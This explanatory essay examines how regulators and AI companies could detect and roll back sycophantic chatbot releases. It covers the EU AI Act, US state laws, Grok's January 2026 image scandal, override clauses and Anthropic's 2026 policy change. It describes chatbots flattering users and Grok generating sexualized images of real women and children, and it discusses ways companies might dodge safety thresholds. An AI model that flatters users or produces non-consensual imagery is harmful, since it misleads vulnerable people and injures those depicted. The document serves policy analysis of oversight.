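Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model already on the market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026.

It is less clear whether the Commission could use this power against a sycophantic chatbot. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, so a model that worsened many people's delusions might qualify. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists only cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It discusses manipulation mainly in terms of influence campaigns and elections, and OpenAI calls its approach to that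 risk exploratory. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks.

Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor New York's RAISE Act gives a regulator the power to withdraw a model. California's act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for notification. CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has passed a bill that also has a 72-hour deadline and requires an annual outside audit of security safeguards.

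These laws also measure harm in a way that misses most behavioral failures. OpenAI's framework, which it wrote partly to comply with California's law, refers to severe harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a chatbot gave 10,000 people bad advice in separate conversations and each lost $150,000, their losses would total $1.5 billion, but it would be hard to call that one incident.

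Another California law, on companion chatbots, deals more directly with everyday behavior. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for a court order as well as money. Adam Raine's parents had already asked for such an order in their 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI. They wanted it to require, among other changes, that ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide methods.

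A court order could bind every later version of a chatbot, whereas a rollback affects only one, so an order is useful against a company that keeps releasing the same fault. But a judge can't easily revise the order when new evidence arrives, and a rule requiring the chatbot to end conversations might leave some people without help. Lawsuits are also far too slow to stop a release that is doing harm now.

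### Grok's image tools in January 2026

Governments can pressure a company faster than you might expect from these laws. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit pictures on the site with Grok, and many used the tool to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

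| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to act |
| 8 | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 | X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user |
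| 26 | The European Commission opened a formal investigation |

X imposed its first restriction after several governments had demanded action but before any country had blocked Grok. Paying subscribers could still use the tool, and it remained available in Grok's separate app. X imposed a broader restriction after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened an investigation. This sequence suggests that government pressure mattered, but X also faced public anger, and the dates alone can't show which had more effect.

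Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok without having to order xAI to restore an earlier version. This was a cruder measure than a rollback, and it also affected people who used Grok for other things. The two countries also controlled when access resumed, and they restored it after X promised or introduced further safeguards. That control gave X a reason to fix the tool instead of waiting for attention to fade.

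xAI could have turned off image editing as soon as the first reports arrived. If the estimate of three million images is right, every day of delay allowed about 270,000 more. Even the later restrictions did not fully work. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later in January still got sexualized images in response to most of their requests.

Regulators would find it harder to respond this way to sycophancy. Anyone could see the images on X, the victims had not agreed to them, and many countries already had laws against them. A flattering reply is usually private, legal and welcome to the user, so outsiders may not learn about the problem until much later.

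### A sycophancy alarm at 2 a.m.

Suppose a company is running a new version of its chatbot on 25% of its traffic and plans to release it to everyone at 6 a.m. on Sunday. At 2 a.m., while everyone on the product team is asleep, a sample of graded replies shows that the share of flattering replies has risen from 4% to 8%, and the evidence passes the agreed alarm level. The share of users who come back each day is also up 1.5%.

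If the service sends 10 million replies a day, the new version produces about 4,200 extra flattering replies an hour at 25% of traffic and 16,700 after a full release. The result by 9 a.m. on Monday depends on what the engineer on duty is allowed to do:

| What happens | Extra flattering replies by 9 a.m. Monday |
|---|---|
| Nobody can act, and the rollout continues | 467,000 |
| The rollout pauses at 25%, but a rollback has to wait for a manager | 129,000 |
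| The engineer orders a rollback, which finishes by 5 a.m. | 12,500 |

Software should pause the rollout immediately, since a false alarm would delay the launch by only a few hours. The engineer should then check that the judge model has not changed and read some of the flagged replies from both versions. If the new version's replies really are more flattering and the old version has passed its other safety checks, the engineer should roll back without waiting for approval. The old version already handles the other 75% of traffic, so capacity is unlikely to be a problem.

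The engagement figures should not affect this decision, because the flattery may explain the 1.5% rise. The engineer should tell the heads of product and safety what is happening, but an objection from product should not stop the rollback unless it shows that the agreed conditions do not hold. For example, the product manager may know that the old version fails to recognize a new kind of crisis.

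An engineer may also have an incentive to wait, because withdrawing a popular version can anger colleagues, while waiting can be defended as following the chain of command. A company can reverse this incentive by requiring a written reason for leaving the new version in place and by never penalizing an engineer for a false alarm that met the agreed conditions.

Resuming the release can wait until the people responsible are awake. The product team can then argue that the limit is too strict or that users benefit from the new version. The head of safety or another executive who doesn't run the product should decide whether to resume, and a disagreement could go to the board's safety committee. If the company changes the limit, the new limit should apply only to later releases.

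## Override clauses and whether commitments hold

The sixth premise also requires people to act on a threshold even when doing so has serious drawbacks. An engineer may have full authority to withdraw a model version that flatters users, but an executive may later restore it. Whether a company keeps to a threshold depends largely on the exceptions it writes into the threshold and on the consequences for the person who orders an override.

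### Why the rule has to come first

Pre-commitment means deciding how to respond to each possible result before anyone has seen the results, and making it hard to do anything else. If a manager can drop a threshold without telling anyone, the company has stated an intention but hasn't committed to much.

A judgment made after the results are in is different because everyone knows which standard favors the release. Suppose a company has five reasonable tests for sycophancy, and a bad version has a 20% chance of passing each one, independently. If the company names one test in advance, it releases the bad version 20% of the time. If it runs all five and argues for whichever one the version passed, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding a case for release. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since each test is defensible by itself.

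The people who write a rule know less than the people who later apply it. They can't foresee that a judge model will change or that the old version will turn out to handle crises badly, so most policies have exceptions.

### The exceptions in Google's policies

Thurgood exempts security fixes and fixes for top-priority bugs from the freeze. This exemption is broader than the one in Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, which covers urgent security fixes and fixes for whatever caused the extra errors. Thurgood's wording lets a team ship a fix for any bug it calls top priority. But teams have a reason not to misuse the label, because it requires everyone to drop their other work until they have fixed the bug.

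Thurgood's policy also makes exceptions based on what used up the budget. The team must work on reliability if its own code or procedures were the cause. It may keep developing features if the cause was a company-wide network fault, load testing, or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases. These exceptions apply only to what engineers work on. The policy lists none for the halt on releases, which makes sense because users suffer equally whoever is at fault.

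Another exclusion covers errors that the monitoring counted by mistake. For a chatbot, these would be the judge model's false alarms. The exclusion would be easy to abuse because a product manager can dispute almost any verdict that a reply was flattering, whereas engineers can usually tell from a log whether a request failed. Under Thurgood's policy, the team must also work on reliability if errors that should have used up the budget went uncounted. A chatbot company that lets its product team strike out false alarms should likewise have someone else search the same sample for failures that the judge missed.

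Disagreements go to the chief technology officer, who can rule on the size of the overspend and the action that follows. This may be the widest exception, because the policy doesn't limit how often the officer may side with the product team or require written reasons.

A second Google policy leaves more to judgment from the start. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through four scenarios using these thresholds:

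| What has happened | Response |
|---|---|
| An automated alert shows the objective is at risk | Reliability engineers investigate |
| They can't protect the objective alone | Developers help |
| The 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause | Reliability engineers stop releases |
| The 90-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause | Executives move more engineers onto the problem |

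In the first scenario, a faulty release of another service makes half of all requests fail for an hour. That uses about 70% of the 30-day budget, and background errors push the total over 100%. Releases continue if the reliability engineers judge a repeat unlikely. In the second scenario, the outage is identical but nobody can explain it, so releases stop after a week, normally until the outage drops out of the 30-day window. Thurgood's policy would halt releases in both cases. Tipton and Bramley say their policy deliberately favors development speed.

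The third scenario is a slow failure. A bad release triples the usual error rate, from 0.05% to 0.15%. Developers get involved after about seven days and ship a fix on day 16 that doesn't work. By then, two weeks of daily releases have followed the faulty one, so a rollback is impractical. Releases stop on day 20, and executives step in on day 60. Everyone has followed the policy, yet the error rate has stayed at three times its usual level for two months. A chatbot company would need a rollback threshold that takes effect in the first few days, while rolling back is still easy.

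In the last scenario, every release causes a brief spike in errors. Tipton and Bramley consider the problem unsolved even though the errors subside between releases. By the same reasoning, a company that repeatedly launched model versions that flattered users, and patched each one within days, would still have a problem.

Finding the cause of a failure is a weaker reason to resume releases for a chatbot than for a web server. OpenAI had a plausible explanation for GPT-4o's flattery within days, but an explanation doesn't show that the next version will flatter less. A company should instead wait until it has measured a fall in the failure rate.

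Google also calls a permitted override a "silver bullet". Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) describe it in *Good housekeeping for error budgets* as a very limited right of product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze, for example before a major conference. They want each use to be burdensome, to count as a failure, and to lead to a written review of how it came about. They also suggest milder responses than a freeze, such as raising the share of reliability work from 5% to 50% while a service is below its objective.

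### How often freezes hold

There is little good evidence on how often companies enforce a freeze. McCoy and Forsgren's survey for Google didn't cover error budgets. The same publication describes Schlumberger, an oil-services company that freezes new features for 30 days when a service exhausts its budget or comes close, but a stated policy doesn't show how often managers waive it. Many teams have no error budget. Catchpoint, which sells monitoring software, found in its survey *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) that about 24% of teams used objectives or error budgets to detect or reduce performance problems.

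The most detailed accounts are unverifiable anecdotes from pseudonymous contributors to an online discussion, *Error Budgets Sound Great in Theory*. One contributor, who claims to be an engineering director, describes four overspent or nearly spent budgets in 18 months. Managers refused or deflected a freeze three times, and the fourth time they approved a one-week freeze that ended after three days. When the team tried blocking releases automatically, management demanded an override after one day, and within a week every release had one.

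Another contributor describes a company where freezes do hold. When less than 25% of the budget remains, software blocks all releases. A vice president who wants an exception must explain it in writing and acknowledge the possible financial penalty. Two executives then decide, and the board hears about every exception they grant. Missing the promised level of service can cost this company $200,000 to $500,000 for one large customer.

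A third contributor admits overriding freezes as a product executive and stopping only after a fault during a demonstration lost a $2 million sale. If these stories are true, freezes hold when the people in charge can see that failures cost money. That is discouraging for a budget that covers flattery, because flattery may keep customers coming back, unlike outages, which drive them away. An executive who overrides the threshold may therefore never lose a sale over it.

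### Code Orange at OpenAI

At an AI company, the person who makes the final decision on a release may also be responsible for growth, as OpenAI's chief executive is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the pressure for growth at OpenAI in October 2025, citing four employees who could read the company's internal messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." He said that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

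A release that raised daily users by 1.5% would have achieved nearly a third of that goal. If it had also exceeded a limit on flattery, the executives deciding whether to withdraw it would have had to choose between enforcing the limit and pursuing their own target.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone waived a safety rule because of the Code Orange. OpenAI's update that same month greatly reduced failures on its mental health tests. But by mid-October, Sam Altman had said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. A published threshold would have let outsiders judge whether OpenAI had reduced the harm enough to justify the change.

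### Clauses about competitors

Some AI companies' safety policies account for competitive pressure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

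Public acknowledgment is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The condition about overall risk is weaker because if five companies each relax their safeguards slightly, each can argue that its change made little difference, although the combined change may be large.

Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause, which broadened over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied whenever a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

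These clauses concern catastrophic risks, and the argument for them doesn't carry over to everyday behavior such as flattery. Anthropic's caution can't protect anyone from a pandemic that a rival's model helps someone start, but a company that keeps its model from flattering users protects them whatever its rivals do.

Suppose a company's chatbot seriously misleads 0.1% of its users and a rival's misleads 0.2%. The company is considering a friendlier version that would mislead 0.15% but keep everyone from leaving. If it keeps the stricter version and 5% of its 100 million users move to the rival, the two chatbots together mislead 105,000 of those 100 million people, compared with 150,000 if it releases the friendlier version. Relaxing the limit would do less harm only if more than half of its users would otherwise leave.

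### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed that language. Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It kept some commitments that apply regardless of what rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

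Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Its thresholds had also proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the planned security was probably beyond any single company. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

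Critics thought Anthropic had dropped its promise when keeping it was about to become burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would weaken their own policies in response. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

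Williams and Freund became more favorable to the new policy after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the clause about rivals had always made the promise conditional. They thought it better to admit this than to keep a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They also valued the new risk reports, which must explain why the company went ahead with a model. And they noted that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from concluding that it had passed a threshold, since passing one could force it to pause.

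Anthropic changed the rule openly, before reaching the levels that would have required the hardest measures. That is more honest than quietly waiving the rule for one model. But it shows that a company can remove a voluntary threshold as easily as it can override one, and a policy that limits only overrides won't prevent removal.

The episode is weaker evidence about thresholds for everyday behavior, which a company is more likely to honor because they require a smaller sacrifice. The old policy could have required Anthropic to stop developing its main product for a long time, based on tests it couldn't interpret clearly. A company that withdraws a flattering version of a model loses some engagement for a few days or weeks, and it can measure the flattery fairly well.

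### What clinical trials do differently

Medical researchers face the same temptation to continue with something they hope will work. In many large trials, an independent board of doctors and statisticians reviews the results during the trial. The board sees how patients on each treatment are doing, but the company and the doctors running the trial usually don't. The stopping rules are agreed in advance. One common rule recommends stopping early for benefit only if the difference is so large that chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 trials.

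The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why this is useful. Doctors believed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would save the lives of heart attack survivors. In 1989, the trial's board recommended stopping two of the drugs because more patients were dying on them than on a placebo. Both drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so they looked successful by that measure alone, much as the GPT-4o update did when OpenAI judged it by users' ratings.

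A chatbot company could copy the separation of roles. The people who decide whether to withdraw a canary could see the graded failures but not the engagement figures, so a rise in daily use couldn't influence them. Outside experts could agree to the stopping rule before the release.

The comparison fails in other respects. A trial tests a fixed treatment against a main outcome chosen in advance, whereas a chatbot may change every week and fail in dozens of ways. A board that meets every few months couldn't supervise those changes. Trial patients have also agreed to take part in an experiment.

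The most important difference is what happens to a company that ignores the advice. Trial boards usually only make recommendations, so a drug company can overrule one, but it would have to explain why when it applied for a regulator's approval to sell the drug. An AI company that overrules its advisers about a flattering chatbot can release it without such approval.

### The case for allowing some overrides

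A company that never allowed overrides would sometimes cause harm by following its own rule. For example, the judge model may have become stricter, so a sound version appears to fail. In the earlier crisis example, a rollback for flattery led to 80 more missed crises a day. Freezes can cause problems too. Hilton and colleagues report that Google expects an unusually bad week after a holiday freeze, when all the delayed changes reach users together.

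Allowing overrides does more good than harm only if managers are right more than L / (B + L) of the time, where B is the harm a correct override prevents and L is the harm a mistaken one causes. If a mistaken override does three times as much harm as a correct one prevents, managers have to be right more than 75% of the time. A company can check whether they are right often enough by keeping a random 5% of users on the old version after each override and comparing the two groups.

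Several arrangements could discourage bad overrides, though each has a weakness:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A decider outside the product team | An executive waiving a limit to meet a growth target | The chief executive overrules or replaces the decider |
| Written, published reasons | Waivers that nobody has to defend | The reasons become standard phrases |
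| Automatic expiry | Temporary waivers that become permanent | Managers keep renewing them |
| A fixed number of waivers per year | Routine use | Managers spend the last ones in December because they can |
| Outside audit | Hidden waivers | The auditor depends on the company for income |

A waiver should have a limit on harm as well as time. In the earlier 2 a.m. example, a full release would produce about 400,000 extra flattering replies a day, or 5.6 million over a two-week waiver. The company could end the waiver after 14 days or a million extra flattering replies, whichever came first. At that rate, it would end after two and a half days. A renewal should count as another waiver.

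Anthropic's policy offers a partial model for audits. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Separately, it requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and not to depend entirely on similar companies for their income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve these reviewers. But a full outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or when the Trust requests one.

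An auditor of behavioral thresholds should pick releases at random, because a company that hides an override won't list it for the auditor. If a company makes 100 releases a year and conceals overrides in five of them, an auditor who checks 30 at random has an 84% chance of finding at least one.

The most promising combination is an outside decider, a limit of a few waivers a year, and publication of every waiver with its result. Publication matters most because it helps enforce the other rules. If the chief executive overrules the decider, employees and users at least find out. None of these rules should apply when a company decides to be more cautious, such as by delaying a version that has passed every test.

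Smaller penalties would also help. One pseudonymous contributor describes replacing the freeze with steps that grew stricter as the budget ran down, from mandatory canary releases to approval by the chief technology officer. The team reached the last step only once in the following year. A manager has much less reason to demand an exception to a one-day delay than to a month without releases.

### Evasion without an override

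A team can also avoid a threshold without asking for a waiver by changing what counts as a release. According to O'Reilly's account of site reliability engineering, when operations staff insist on reviewing every launch, developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates." A chatbot team could similarly call a new personality a prompt adjustment, which is a good reason to define a release by its effect on replies.

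The choice of judge can decide the result too. Suppose 6% of a version's replies are sycophantic, and the company allows at most 5% confirmed failures. A judge model that catches 90% of the sycophantic replies would flag 5.4% of all replies, so the version would fail, but with a judge that catches only 75%, the figure would be 4.5% and it would pass. The team may prefer the second judge for an innocent reason, such as its lower cost.

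Moving the baseline is harder to classify, because companies should correct bad thresholds. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, 12% of teams with objectives reviewed them after exceeding their error budgets. Some had probably set unrealistic objectives, and others may have found it easier to change the objective than to improve the service.

Anthropic's published record of changes contains examples that readers could interpret either way:

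- In 2024, Anthropic completed an evaluation three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said that the shorter interval led to rushed tests.
- In May 2025, it narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, in the same month that it first applied the standard. It argued that the relevant threats didn't justify protection against them.
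- On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic revised the definition again in April and July.

Each change has a plausible reason, and Anthropic's existing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models already covered some of what the old research threshold required. But Anthropic changed the deadline and the standard just as each began to constrain it, and changed the research threshold when that was about to constrain it too. Outsiders can notice this pattern because Anthropic dates and explains its revisions, but they would have no such record if a company changed its private definition of flattery.

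The best protection is to version the definition, the judge and the limit together, and to apply any change only to releases that nobody has tested yet. The company should also score the old and new models under both definitions. Suppose a new model flatters users in 8% of replies under the old definition and 4.5% under the new one, so changing the definition brings it below a 5% limit. If the previous model scores 4% and 2.5%, the new model flatters users about twice as often under either definition, and the company shouldn't release it.
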